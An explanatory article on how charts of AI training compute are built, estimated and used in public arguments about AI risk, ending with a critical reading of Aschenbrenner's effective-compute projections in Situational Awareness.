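# Charts of AI training compute in public arguments about AI risk

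## What does a chart of training compute show?

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. A chart of training compute plots that number for many models against their release dates. Since 2018 such charts have appeared in newspapers, Senate testimony, official reports and campaign material, often to support the claim that AI is becoming dangerous. The best known come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in computing, data and investment; Our World in Data, a website that publishes charts about long-run global change; and *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner.

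### What the number counts

Most current AI models are neural networks, which pass data through layers of simple processing units joined by connections of different strengths. Developers train a network by repeatedly running examples through it, measuring its errors and automatically adjusting the connection strengths to reduce them, an enormous number of times. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts, divides training into two stages. In pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or sound over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training refines the model for particular purposes and usually uses less computation.

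The unit of training compute is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two decimal numbers. AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier from the University of Toronto, went through 1.2 million images about 90 times in training. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* puts the total at about 470 quadrillion FLOP, or 4.7 × 10¹⁷. Some charts give this as 470 petaFLOP, where one petaFLOP is a quadrillion (10¹⁵) FLOP.

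FLOP in this sense is a count of operations, while chip makers quote operations per second, which are written almost the same way (FLOPS, or FLOP/s). A high-end graphics card, the NVIDIA RTX 3090, performs roughly 35 trillion operations a second, and Our World in Data's *Scaling up* (2025) puts its output over a full year at 1.1 million petaFLOP. Training the largest model on the chart at that time would have taken one such card about 45,000 years.

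Training-compute charts leave out inference compute, the computation a model uses each time it answers. This omission matters more than it once did. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI systems improved for most of the past decade largely because developers trained them with more compute, but since January 2025 the gains have come increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute for longer when they are used. Epoch AI charts inference separately, and its *Data Insights* puts growth in the world's capacity for "agentic" inference, in which models carry out tasks rather than just answer, at 4.6-fold in a year. Training-compute charts also leave out the experiments that come before a finished model. A March 2026 headline in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts final training runs at a minority of what companies spend on computing for research and development.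 Each dot on the chart therefore shows only the compute used to train one finished model, and a company's total computing is a good deal larger.

### How to read the chart

In the standard version, each dot is one model, with its date on the horizontal axis and its training compute on the vertical axis. The vertical axis is logarithmic, so equal distances represent equal multiples. In the chart in Our World in Data's *The brief history of artificial intelligence* (2022), each grid line marks a hundred times as much computation as the line below it. People who work with these charts count in orders of magnitude (OOMs). One OOM is a factor of ten, so each of those grid steps is two OOMs, and half an OOM is a factor of about 3.2.

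Four well-known models, with Epoch AI's figures for their training compute, show why hardly anyone draws the chart with an ordinary axis.

| Model | Published | Training compute (FLOP) | OOMs above AlexNet | Height on an ordinary axis one metre tall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | September 2012 | 4.7 × 10¹⁷ | 0 | a millionth of a millimetre |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 5.8 | 0.6 millimetres |
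| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 7.7 | 4 centimetres |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 9.0 | 1 metre |

On a linear axis, everything before 2023 would lie flat along the bottom, with one spike at the right-hand edge. The logarithmic axis makes the early history visible, but it also makes the rise from AlexNet to GPT-3 look nearly twice as tall as the rise from GPT-3 to Grok 4, although the later rise added more than a thousand times as many operations.

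On a logarithmic axis, steady exponential growth, meaning growth by the same multiple every year, appears as a straight line whose slope shows the growth rate. This is easy to forget, and psychologists have run experiments on how often people do. The scale also makes errors look small. Many of the dots are estimates that, according to Epoch AI's labels, may be off by a factor of 3 to 30 in either direction, and a factor of 3 moves a dot by only about half an order of magnitude.

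### What 4.4 times a year amounts to

Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of notable models has grown by a factor of 4.4 a year since 2010, or 0.64 orders of magnitude a year. The doubling time is the logarithm of 2 divided by the logarithm of 4.4, which is 0.47 years, or about 5.6 months. Over ten years, this rate multiplies training compute by 4.4¹⁰, or about 2.7 million.

The usual comparison is with Moore's law, which says that the number of transistors on a given area of chip doubles roughly every two years. People often loosen it to say that computing performance doubles every two years. At that rate, performance doubles five times in a decade, growing by a factor of 32. On the chart, a Moore's law line would climb 1.5 OOMs in a decade, while the training-compute line climbs 6.4. The training-compute line is only about four times as steep, but if both lines started at the same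 value, it would end about 85,000 times higher.

Better chips cannot account for a gap of that size. Epoch AI attributes most of the growth to increased spending, with developers buying more chips, running them in parallel and training for longer. The chart therefore largely shows how much companies have been willing to spend.

Small differences in the annual growth rate also compound into large ones over a decade. The regression table on the same Epoch AI page gives 4.7 times a year rather than 4.4, with a 90% confidence interval from 4.3 to 5.2. At 4.7, the ten-year factor is about 5.3 million, almost double the factor at 4.4. Nobody could tell the two lines apart by eye, and the difference does not matter for most arguments about AI, but it is a reason not to rely on the exact multiple.

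### Where the charts come from

The first of these charts to become widely known appeared in OpenAI's *AI and compute* (16 May 2018). It covered 15 systems, from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that taught itself to play the board game Go. OpenAI found that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown more than 300,000-fold since 2012, doubling every 3.4 months, or growing about tenfold a year. Under Moore's law, with a doubling every two years, it would have grown sevenfold. The original version of the post, quoted by the research group AI Impacts, gave a doubling time of 3.5 months for AI, and a doubling time of 18 months and a twelvefold increase for Moore's law. A later addendum extended the data back to 1959 and found that compute had doubled about every two years until 2012.

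Epoch AI now lists AlphaGo Zero at 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which would mean it used about 1,400 times as much training compute as AlexNet, rather than the headline figure of 300,000 times. The broad finding that training compute has grown much faster than Moore's law since about 2012 does not depend on that one data point.

In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) found the same broad pattern in a much larger dataset of 123 systems going back to 1952. Training compute doubled roughly every 20 months before 2010 and roughly every 6 months afterwards. They also identified a group of very large models, starting in late 2015, whose training compute began two to three orders of magnitude above the rest and doubled about every 10 months, though they were not confident that this group was separate. They suggested that OpenAI had found a faster rate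 because it fitted a single trend to a small sample that mixed the two groups.

The slope depends on which models are plotted. Epoch AI, which expanded the 2022 dataset into its present database, plots "notable" models, meaning those that set a record on a recognised test, drew many citations or users, cost a lot to train or mattered historically. Epoch AI's *Inclusion* counts 3,545 models in the whole database in June 2026 and calls its coverage before 2010 "quite sparse". Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that training compute for frontier language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020. That is close to the rate for notable models in general, so the recent trend does not seem to depend on which of the two groups is plotted.

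Our World in Data has redrawn Epoch AI's data several times for a general audience. Its interactive chart *Computation used to train notable artificial intelligence systems, by domain* (2025) sorts the dots by what the systems do. A newer one, *Notable AI models*, uses colour to separate figures that developers reported from figures that Epoch AI estimated. In a 2022 essay, the site's founder, Max Roser, titled his chart "As training computation has increased, AI systems have become more powerful". The axes show the increase in computation, but to see that the systems became more powerful, a reader has to know already that DALL-E and PaLM, near the top right, could do things that systems lower down could not.

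Veronika Samborska's January 2025 article, *Scaling up*, makes the same case at length. It explains that developers increase compute, training data and the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) together. A model needs more parameters to absorb more data, and training more parameters takes more compute. Since 2010, compute has doubled about every six months, data every nine to ten months and parameters every year. Samborska argues that much of the recent improvement in AI came from this growth rather than from scientific breakthroughs. In one of her examples, early language models struggled with three-digit addition, while larger ones handled it easily.

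### Inputs, capabilities and harms

An input chart plots something that goes into AI systems, such as compute, data or money. A capability chart plots what systems can do, usually as test scores. Roser's essay also includes a capability chart, which sets human performance at zero and each system's starting score at −100. The lines for handwriting recognition, speech recognition, reading and other skills cross zero one after another. Epoch AI now shows a compute trend and a capability trend on the same dashboard, with capability measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived in September 2024, against 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Showing both trends makes a better argument than showing one, but their rising together doesn't prove that more compute causes the gains in capability.

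A chart of harms would have to plot, for example, money lost to AI-assisted fraud or break-ins in which an AI system took part. Such data are harder to find. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the evidence uneven. It is robust for harms from AI-generated media and for cybersecurity vulnerabilities, but for risks from future capabilities it rests on modelling, laboratory studies and theory. The catastrophes that worry many of the people who show compute charts have not happened, so there are no data on them to plot. This may partly explain why public arguments rely so heavily on charts of inputs. Compute can be counted, and in 2018 OpenAI called it "unusually quantifiable" compared with data and algorithms.

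### The argument the chart belongs to

When somebody shows a training-compute chart as a warning, the full argument runs roughly like this:

1. Training compute is growing very fast.
2. More training compute yields more capable systems. (This is the capability step.)
3. More capable systems bring more danger, for some reason that the speaker can give. (This is the risk step.)

The chart shows only the first claim, that training compute has grown. The step from compute to capability requires evidence about how performance changes with compute, and the step from capability to risk requires an explanation of how a capable system comes to do harm. Someone could accept all the data in the chart and still reject either step.

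People have drawn quite different conclusions from the same data. *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey 2018) raised the concern that growth at the rate OpenAI reported would soon become unaffordable. OpenAI's addendum recommended more public money for academic AI research, since some of that research was becoming too expensive for universities. Sevilla and colleagues stressed the strategic importance of hardware and engineers. None of these conclusions depends on a link between compute and risk.

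OpenAI's original post contained the whole argument in compressed form. To link compute to capability, OpenAI observed that, within many domains, "more compute seems to lead predictably to better performance". It then concluded that the mere possibility of rapid gains in capability made work on safety and malicious use urgent already. It left readers to work out why a more capable system would be less safe or more useful to criminals. That may have been reasonable in a post for people who followed AI research, but newspaper readers are less likely to be able to supply the missing reasoning.

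*Scaling up*, an article for the general public, has the same imbalance. Nearly all of it concerns growth in inputs and the capability step. The risk step gets one conditional sentence: if models suddenly developed harmful behaviours just by getting bigger, people would find it harder to anticipate and control them. That is a reason for the risk step, but it depends on abilities appearing abruptly, and Samborska reports in an endnote that some researchers attribute the abruptness to the choice of test.

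## How are the numbers estimated, and do they still track the leading models?

Developers often don't disclose how much compute they used to train a new model, so many of the points on the chart are estimates. These estimates are good enough to show that training compute grew roughly four- or fivefold a year for more than a decade. But they are a much poorer record of the present, because outsiders have had little information about the most capable models since early 2025.

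### From published details to a dot

When a developer reports a total, Epoch AI enters it. Otherwise, according to Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a page of the database's documentation, staff prefer to count the operations from the size of the model and the amount of data. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how the parameters should change. That gives the rule of thumb

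training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens. Multiplying the two numbers together and then by six gives 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP, close to the 3.1 × 10²³ in Epoch AI's table. Some newer models send each token through only part of the network, so only the parameters in that part count. Counting operations works well when the details are public. For the Transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, Epoch AI's layer-by-layer example comes to 7.0 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, close to the 7.4 × 10¹⁸ in its table.

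If the developer describes the hardware instead, the calculation is

training compute = chips × peak speed × time × utilisation.

Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that chips reach in practice, since they spend part of their time waiting for memory or for each other. Epoch AI puts it at 30 to 50% for large runs. Our World in Data cites Epoch AI's example of a disclosure that would support a confident estimate, which is that a model was trained on 30,000 H100s for 45 days. The H100 is an NVIDIA chip with a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, and 45 days is 3.9 million seconds. At 40% utilisation, the total is 4.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It would be 3.5 × 10²⁵ at 30% and 5.8 × 10²⁵ at 50%, so any utilisation in the usual range gives a total within about a quarter of the 40% estimate.

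The usual utilisation range may not cover newer kinds of training. In reinforcement learning, a form of post-training, a model attempts tasks and software rewards it for success, so the chips spend much of their time generating answers. Denain and Wu (2026) assume a utilisation of 5 to 20% for this work in the main text of *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* and 1 to 10% in the appendix. At 10%, the same 30,000 chips running for the same 45 days would perform a quarter as many operations as at 40%.

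Epoch AI can also estimate compute from the cost of a training run. Dividing the cost by the hourly rental price of a chip gives chip-hours, which the hardware formula converts to FLOP. Denain and Wu use prices of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour and 15 to 35% utilisation for pre-training. On those assumptions, a $100 million run would use between 1.8 × 10²⁵ and 8.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

When even a model's cost is unknown, Epoch AI estimates its compute from test scores. It takes other models whose compute and scores are both known, fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute for each test, and reads off the compute at which the curve reaches the model's score. For the leading language models of 2024, it fitted the curves only to models at least roughly as efficient with compute as Meta's Llama 3 family. This method assumes that more compute means better scores, so the resulting dots can't be used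 as evidence for that claim, and Epoch AI tells analysts to exclude them when studying the relationship. Our World in Data's two-colour chart shows them in the same colour as every other estimate.

### How far off a dot can be

Epoch AI grades each entry by how far the true value might be from the recorded one. It has 90% confidence that the true value is within a factor of 3 for entries graded "Confident", 10 for "Likely" and 31 for "Speculative". The grade is based on the least certain of three figures (compute, parameters and data), so the compute figure is sometimes more certain than the grade suggests.

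Epoch AI labels its GPT-4 estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP Speculative. It used secondhand reports to roughly estimate the hardware and the length of the training run. A factor of 31 in either direction gives a range from 6.8 × 10²³, about twice the figure for GPT-3, to 6.5 × 10²⁶, above the figure for Grok 4. Epoch AI marks Speculative estimates with a small question mark on its own graph.

Errors like this have little effect on a long trend if some estimates are too high and others too low. The notable-models line is based on 428 models, and Epoch AI assumes that the estimates have no overall bias. An error shared by all the recent closed models would be more serious. If every estimate at the end of a five-year trend were three times too high, a measured growth rate of 5 times a year would mean a true rate of about 4 times a year.

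### Which models get a dot

A model counts as notable if it meets any one of Epoch AI's criteria, some of which have numerical cut-offs. These are currently more than 5,000 citations, more than a million monthly users, or a training cost above $1 million or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model to date, whichever is greater. Staff can also add models that seem equally notable. The citation cut-off used to be lower; *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), which forecasts how many models will pass various compute thresholds, gives it as 1,000 for the same dataset.

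These rules probably steepen the line somewhat. The cost criterion admits models because they used a lot of compute, and there is no matching criterion for low compute. The models at the left of the chart were far too cheap to qualify on cost, so the criterion mostly adds dots at the upper right. Recent small models from universities are left out at first, and perhaps permanently, because citations take years to accumulate. When a model comes in several sizes, Epoch AI favors the version that used the most compute. It also notes that models with less compute are less likely to meet the criteria or to have public documentation. However, some of the largest recent runs are missing because their developers disclosed so little, which has the opposite effect on the line.

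The notable set still contains some very small models. PeptideBERT, a biology model from August 2023, used about a tenth of the compute of AlexNet, which is eleven years older. This is one reason the line for all notable models is a poor guide to any particular model. Its slope reflects a broad mix of research, while arguments about danger usually concern the few models that used the most compute.

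### Why the published rates differ

Epoch AI has published growth rates from about 4 to nearly 10 times a year, all from versions of the same database.

| Models included | Period | Growth per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1× | 3.7 to 4.6 |
| All notable models | 2010 to September 2025 | 4.4× (headline), 4.7× (regression) | 4.3 to 5.2 (regression) |
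| Ten largest at time of release | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3× | 4.9 to 5.7 |
| Ten largest, without two AlphaGo systems | 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2× | 3.6 to 4.9 |
| Notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5× | 7.4 to 12.2 |
| Ten largest language models | mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0× | 3.1 to 7.3 |
| Five largest language models | since 2020 | 5× | 4 to 6 |

The estimated growth rate depends heavily on which models are counted. Over the same fourteen years, notable models grew 4.1-fold a year and the ten largest grew 5.3-fold, a difference that compounds to a factor of about 36. The 9.5-fold rate for language models is high mostly because they started well below the largest systems in other fields and caught up around 2020. After that, as far as Epoch AI can tell, they grew at about the same rate as the rest of the frontier.

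The estimated growth rate also depends on the period covered and the shape of the fitted line. If Epoch AI had stopped at June 2020, just after GPT-3, it would have found growth of 3.2 times a year for notable models and 6.9 for the ten largest. A single straight line through the ten largest models gives 5.3, but a line with a bend around 2018 fits better and gives 4.2 after the bend. Epoch AI tentatively suggests that researchers first used spare capacity on existing hardware to run larger experiments, and then needed large dedicated clusters to go further.

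Even the bend depends on two data points. In the 2024 analysis, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two of DeepMind's Go programs, were such outliers that including them lowers the rate after 2018 from 4.2 to 3.3. In the newer table, AlphaGo Zero has a tenth of the compute of GNMT, Google's translation system from the year before, and is no longer an outlier.

Epoch AI recommends summarising all this as growth of 4 to 5 times a year, and checked this range by projecting forward from GPT-3. The projection for March 2023 was 1 to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the estimate for GPT-4, released that month, is about 2 × 10²⁵. This is a reasonable check on the trend, but weaker than it looks, because the GPT-4 figure is itself Speculative. The growth rates available in June 2020 would have given a projection between 0.8 and 7 × 10²⁵.

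The choice between growth rates of 4 and 5 times a year matters mainly for projections. Over five years, training compute would grow by a factor of about 1,000 at the lower rate and about 3,100 at the higher one.

### More chips, longer runs, better chips

Epoch AI splits the growth in training compute for the largest models since 2018 into the number of chips, which grew by a factor of 1.69 a year, the length of training runs, which grew by 1.53, and the speed of each chip, which grew by 1.41. On a logarithmic scale, more chips account for about 40% of the growth, longer runs for a third and faster chips for the rest. The three factors multiply to 3.6, a little below the measured 4.2, because data on each factor are missing for different models. More chips and longer runs cost more, and Epoch AI finds that training costs have risen by a factor of 3.5 a year.

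Longer training runs will soon stop adding to compute growth. A developer who trains for a year finishes with a model built on year-old chips and methods, so beyond a certain length it is better to start later. Epoch AI puts that length at about nine months and expects frontier runs to reach it around 2027, with a 90% interval from 2025 to 2029. If runs stopped getting longer, growth in training compute would fall from 4.2 times a year to about 2.7 times, unless developers added chips faster.

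### The leading models without dots

Our World in Data's two-colour chart marks a figure as reported if Epoch AI's sources include the developer's own number, and as estimated otherwise. The chart omits models for which Epoch AI has no figure, which now include many of the leading models.

In September 2026, the three highest scorers that Epoch AI named on its capabilities index were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The table that accompanies Epoch AI's training-compute chart has no reported or estimated figure for any of them. The table ends in September 2025 with Qwen3-Max, from the Chinese company Alibaba. Its latest general-purpose model from Google DeepMind is Gemini 1.5 Pro, from February 2024, and its latest Anthropic model is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025. It omits GPT-5, and its latest large OpenAI model is GPT-4.5, also from February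 2025.

Training compute is easier to estimate for models whose developers publish the details, but many of these models used much less of it. DeepSeek-V3, released by a Chinese company in December 2024, used an estimated 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a hundredth of the estimate for Grok 3, which came out two months later. In a note to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the analyst Josh You acknowledges "limited data for closed frontier models beyond early 2025".

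The gap makes it hard to say whether the trend has continued. In September 2026 Epoch AI still named Grok 4, released by Elon Musk's company xAI in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the record had kept growing fivefold a year, it would have passed 3 × 10²⁷ by then. The public data don't show whether growth slowed or somebody trained a larger model without disclosing enough for an estimate.

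Epoch AI's dashboard, updated in November 2026, still shows training compute for the largest language models growing 5-fold a year since 2020, for a total increase of about 10,000-fold. At that rate, a 10,000-fold increase from the start of 2020 would take 5.7 years and end around autumn 2025. This is weak evidence, because the figures are rounded, that the trend line's latest data are about a year old.

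The figures for the closed models of 2026 are guesses. *My picture of the present in AI*, a page on the forum LessWrong, includes the suggestion that Anthropic's Mythos is plausibly one of the first models big enough to make good use of 10²⁷ FLOP. The reasoning uses the counting formula to work back from compute to model size. If a model should be trained on about 120 tokens per active parameter, 10²⁷ FLOP calls for about 1.2 trillion active parameters, and probably 5 to 10 trillion in total. This is an informed guess about how much compute a model of that size could make good use of, and Anthropic may have used more or less.

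### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

Until 2025, each new generation of GPT used roughly 100 times as much training compute as the one before. But Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that the final training run of GPT-5, released in August 2025, very likely used less compute than that of GPT-4.5, released six months earlier. OpenAI has not confirmed this, and Epoch AI calls the exact numbers uncertain.

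The explanation is post-training. Until recently, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Around September 2024 they found ways to train models to reason at length before answering, which made post-training a much better use of extra compute. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the new techniques let a developer cut pre-training about tenfold without losing performance. In its example, a model that would have needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training could do as well with $20 million of pre-training and the same amount of post-training.

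OpenAI could have applied the same techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, because it was under pressure from competitors and post-training a larger model takes more experiments, computing and specially prepared data. In *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, Josh You says he believes OpenAI had judged GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic.

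GPT-5 was an extreme case of something more general. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its training compute, by Epoch AI's estimates. Over the same period a trend of 5 times a year would give a factor of 56. The largest runs did roughly keep to the trend, but the models that used the most compute were not always the best ones. A reader who takes the top edge of the chart for the leading edge of AI will therefore overstate how much compute went into the best models of 2024 and 2025. (What this means for the link between compute and capability is a separate matter.)

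Epoch AI expected the departure to be temporary. By one estimate, developers could multiply post-training compute by ten every four months. If it started at 1% of pre-training compute, it would match pre-training after eight months, and further growth would then greatly increase the total. Epoch AI therefore forecast that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, but nobody outside the company can check the forecast without a published estimate of the model's training compute.

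The growth of post-training also makes it less clear what the vertical axis measures. Epoch AI describes its figure as total training compute including pre-training, but records fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model, in a separate column. Our World in Data reproduces a description of the figure as pre-training plus fine-tuning. This difference mattered little when post-training was 1% of the total. It is also unclear whether to count the compute of a large model that generates training data for a smaller one. A developer could therefore have two defensible totals for the same model, but the chart can show only one.

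### What happens before the final run

Before a final training run, developers run smaller experiments, generate data and train models that they never release. In January 2026 two Chinese AI companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, listed their shares in Hong Kong and had to disclose what they spent on computing for research and development. Denain and Wu compared that spending with the estimated cost of the companies' final runs, and added an earlier estimate for OpenAI. Final runs made up 9.6% of the $5 billion OpenAI spent in 2024, 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million and 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million.

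The MiniMax share depends heavily on one model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo family, the share falls to 12.2%. The percentages also measure spending rather than operations. Experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of operations than of spending. Even so, three companies of very different sizes all spent most of their research computing budgets on work that the chart leaves out.

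The chart shows the right growth rate for total development compute only if final runs take a constant share of it. That share probably changed with GPT-5. Its final run was smaller than GPT-4.5's, but OpenAI's projected spending on research computing rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 did.

A company's stock of chips may now be easier to track than its training runs. OpenAI has disclosed that the data centres it rents had 0.2 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that this is equivalent to about 100,000, 400,000 and 1.7 million H100s, or growth of around 4 times a year, but calls these estimates more tentative than its usual data. At 40% utilisation, 1.7 million H100s could repeat Grok 4's training run in about nine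 days, although OpenAI also needs its chips to run experiments and serve users.

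## What does "counting the OOMs" add to the compute chart?

A compute chart counts an operation performed in 2024 the same as one performed in 2012, although developers in 2024 could do far more with it. Leopold Aschenbrenner corrects for this in *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first chapter of *Situational Awareness* (June 2024). He multiplies training compute by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year and calls the product effective compute. If a better training method matches an older model's performance with a tenth of the operations, a training run that uses as many operations as the older model did has one OOM more effective compute.

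He then extends the line to the end of 2027 and puts levels of human schooling beside it. He concludes that it is "strikingly plausible" that by 2027 models will do the work of an AI researcher or engineer, which is roughly what he means by artificial general intelligence (AGI). He writes that accepting this only requires "believing in straight lines on a graph".

### Two trends of half an OOM a year

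Aschenbrenner takes his compute figures from Epoch AI. The last column below works out the growth from the unrounded figures.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Growth as he gives it | Growth from the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | about 4 × 10²¹ | | |
| GPT-3 (2020) | about 3 × 10²³ | about 2 OOMs | 1.9 OOMs |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 8 × 10²⁴ to 4 × 10²⁵ | about 1.5 to 2 OOMs | 1.4 to 2.1 OOMs |

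The rounding does little harm. It probably explains why he says GPT-4 used 3,000 to 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-2, when his table gives 2,000 to 10,000. Adding the rounded 2 and 1.5 gives 3.5 OOMs, or about 3,200 times.

For the longer run, Aschenbrenner uses a rate of about 0.5 OOMs a year, or 3.2-fold, a little below the 4- to 5-fold that Epoch AI recommends. Between GPT-2 and GPT-4, compute grew by nearly twice as many OOMs a year. Like Epoch AI, he attributes the faster growth to spare hardware capacity, which he thinks the jump to GPT-3 used up.

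Aschenbrenner estimates that algorithmic efficiency also improves by about 0.5 OOMs a year. The best data come from ImageNet, a standard test of labelling photographs, where the compute needed for a given accuracy fell at that rate from 2012 to 2021. Epoch AI found a similar rate for language models from 2012 to 2023, with wider error bars. The leading companies had stopped publishing their methods by then, so for recent models he infers the gains from published techniques and prices. One technique, Chinchilla scaling, balances model size and training data better, which cuts the compute needed by at least a factor of three.

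Aschenbrenner's price evidence looks more dramatic. He estimates that the cost of getting about half the problems right on MATH, a set of high-school competition problems, fell by nearly 3 OOMs in under two years. His footnote multiplies two factors, 20 and 30, to get 600, and one of them relies on a friend's guess about what a Google model cost to run. He also notes that these are savings in running models, and that savings in training them may differ.

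### Adding the OOMs

On a logarithmic scale, multiplying two quantities means adding their OOMs, hence the "counting".

| | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3.5 to 4 OOMs | 2 OOMs very likely, 3 plausible |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1 to 2 OOMs | 1 to 3 OOMs, best guess 2 |
| Effective compute | 4.5 to 6 OOMs | 3 to 6 OOMs, best guess about 5 |

The ranges add up correctly, but Aschenbrenner's best guess of 5 OOMs, a factor of about 100,000, is higher than the trends give over four years. Two trends of 0.5 OOMs a year add up to 4 OOMs, a factor of 10,000. He may be counting nearly five years. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, 4.8 years before the end of 2027, and 1 OOM a year over that period gives 4.8 OOMs. Taking training compute at the top of its range would also give about 5. The difference matters because the chapter's central claim is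 that the next jump will be about as big as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and 4 OOMs is below the range for that earlier jump, while 5 is within it.

To show the scale of the change, Aschenbrenner supposes that GPT-4 took three months to train and says that a leading company in 2027 will be able to train an equally good model in a minute. Three months is about 130,000 minutes, or 5.1 OOMs, so the arithmetic works if effective compute grows by 5 OOMs. At 4 OOMs the run would take 13 minutes, and at 3 OOMs about two hours. In practice no developer could split one training run across enough chips to finish it in a minute, and a footnote gives the more realistic version, about 1,440 GPT-4-level models in a day. Both versions describe how quickly a company could reproduce GPT-4. Aschenbrenner uses the school-age labels to describe what the company would get by spending all that compute on one new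 model instead.

### From preschooler to smart high schooler

The chapter's main chart plots effective compute on a logarithmic scale against the year. Labels beside the vertical axis mark GPT-2's level as "preschooler", GPT-3's as "elementary schooler", and GPT-4's as "smart high schooler". The projection continues up to an automated AI researcher.

These labels connect the growth in inputs to capability. Without them, the graph would show only that the product of two inputs has grown very fast, and a reader would have no idea what another five OOMs might make possible. Aschenbrenner supports each label with examples. GPT-2 could put together a few plausible sentences but barely count to five. GPT-3 could correct grammar and do some very basic arithmetic. GPT-4 could write and debug fairly sophisticated code, and it beat most high-school students on the SAT and Advanced Placement exams.

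The examples show enormous progress, but they are analogies. Nobody has measured the distance between a preschooler and a high schooler in OOMs, and any measurement would depend on the task. GPT-4 does well against teenagers in exams but badly on anything that takes a student a term, because by Aschenbrenner's estimate it could think coherently for only the equivalent of a few minutes. He also notes that people learn from a tiny fraction of the data that models need, which is a large part of what makes a preschooler impressive. He calls the comparison "difficult and flawed" but thinks it is informative.

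He explains the unevenness by saying that GPT-4 mostly had the raw intelligence already, but developers had not yet learned how to bring it out. The next part gives some evidence for this. But the explanation makes the labels very hard to test, because a defender can blame any missing ability on poor use of the model. The labels are easier to defend as a rough way to convey the size of the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which hardly anyone who used both would dispute. Using them to predict the next jump also requires assuming that equal distances up the axis will keep producing equally impressive improvements. Scaling laws are fitted formulas that relate a model's prediction error to its compute, and they don't convert either into school years.

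### Unhobbling, the part that is not on the graph

Effective compute covers improvements to the base model, the network after pre-training. Aschenbrenner separately counts a third kind of progress, "unhobbling", which is his word for the gains from further training, tools and longer reasoning that bring out abilities the base model already has. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and training reinforces the kinds they prefer. Others are letting a model work through a problem step by step, giving it a web browser, and having it plan and criticise its own work.

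He cites large effects. Human raters liked a small model with RLHF as much as a model more than 100 times bigger without it. On mathematics, step-by-step reasoning was worth more than a tenfold increase in effective compute. On a set of tasks from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, the GPT-4 base model scored 5%, the released version scored 20%, and later versions with better tools and training reached nearly 40%. Pre-training was the same throughout, so this is decent evidence that a base model's first scores can understate what it can do.

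These gains are measured in different units. A hundredfold gain in how much raters like a model's answers cannot be multiplied by a tenfold gain in mathematics, and neither converts cleanly into operations. Aschenbrenner guesses that unhobbling is at least roughly as important as each of the other two factors, but he leaves it off the graph and says so in the caption.

He expects the largest future improvement of this kind to come from letting models think for longer. He equates 100 tokens with a minute of human thought, so the few hundred tokens GPT-4 could use well correspond to a few minutes, and millions of tokens to months of full-time work. To estimate the benefit, he borrows a result from the board game Hex, where a program could make up for 1 OOM less training compute by using about 1.2 OOMs more compute while playing. If the same held for language models, which he acknowledges is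 a big assumption, 4 OOMs more thinking would be worth about 3 OOMs of training, very roughly the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

The graph is a poor summary of his forecast because it leaves out unhobbling. He expects unhobbling to turn chatbots into something like a remote colleague, who can take on a project and work on it for weeks. A reader who sees only the line and the labels could easily expect just a much cleverer chatbot, the view he warns against.

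### What could stop it

The main caveat in the chapter is the "data wall". Meta trained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens, and one large public collection of web text comes to about 30 trillion after simple removal of duplicates. Aschenbrenner concludes that Llama 3 was using basically all the data, although by his own figures it was using about half. Repeating the same text helps for a while, but the benefit falls to almost nothing after about 16 repetitions, according to academic work he cites. He writes that without a new approach, progress would level off despite the huge investments.

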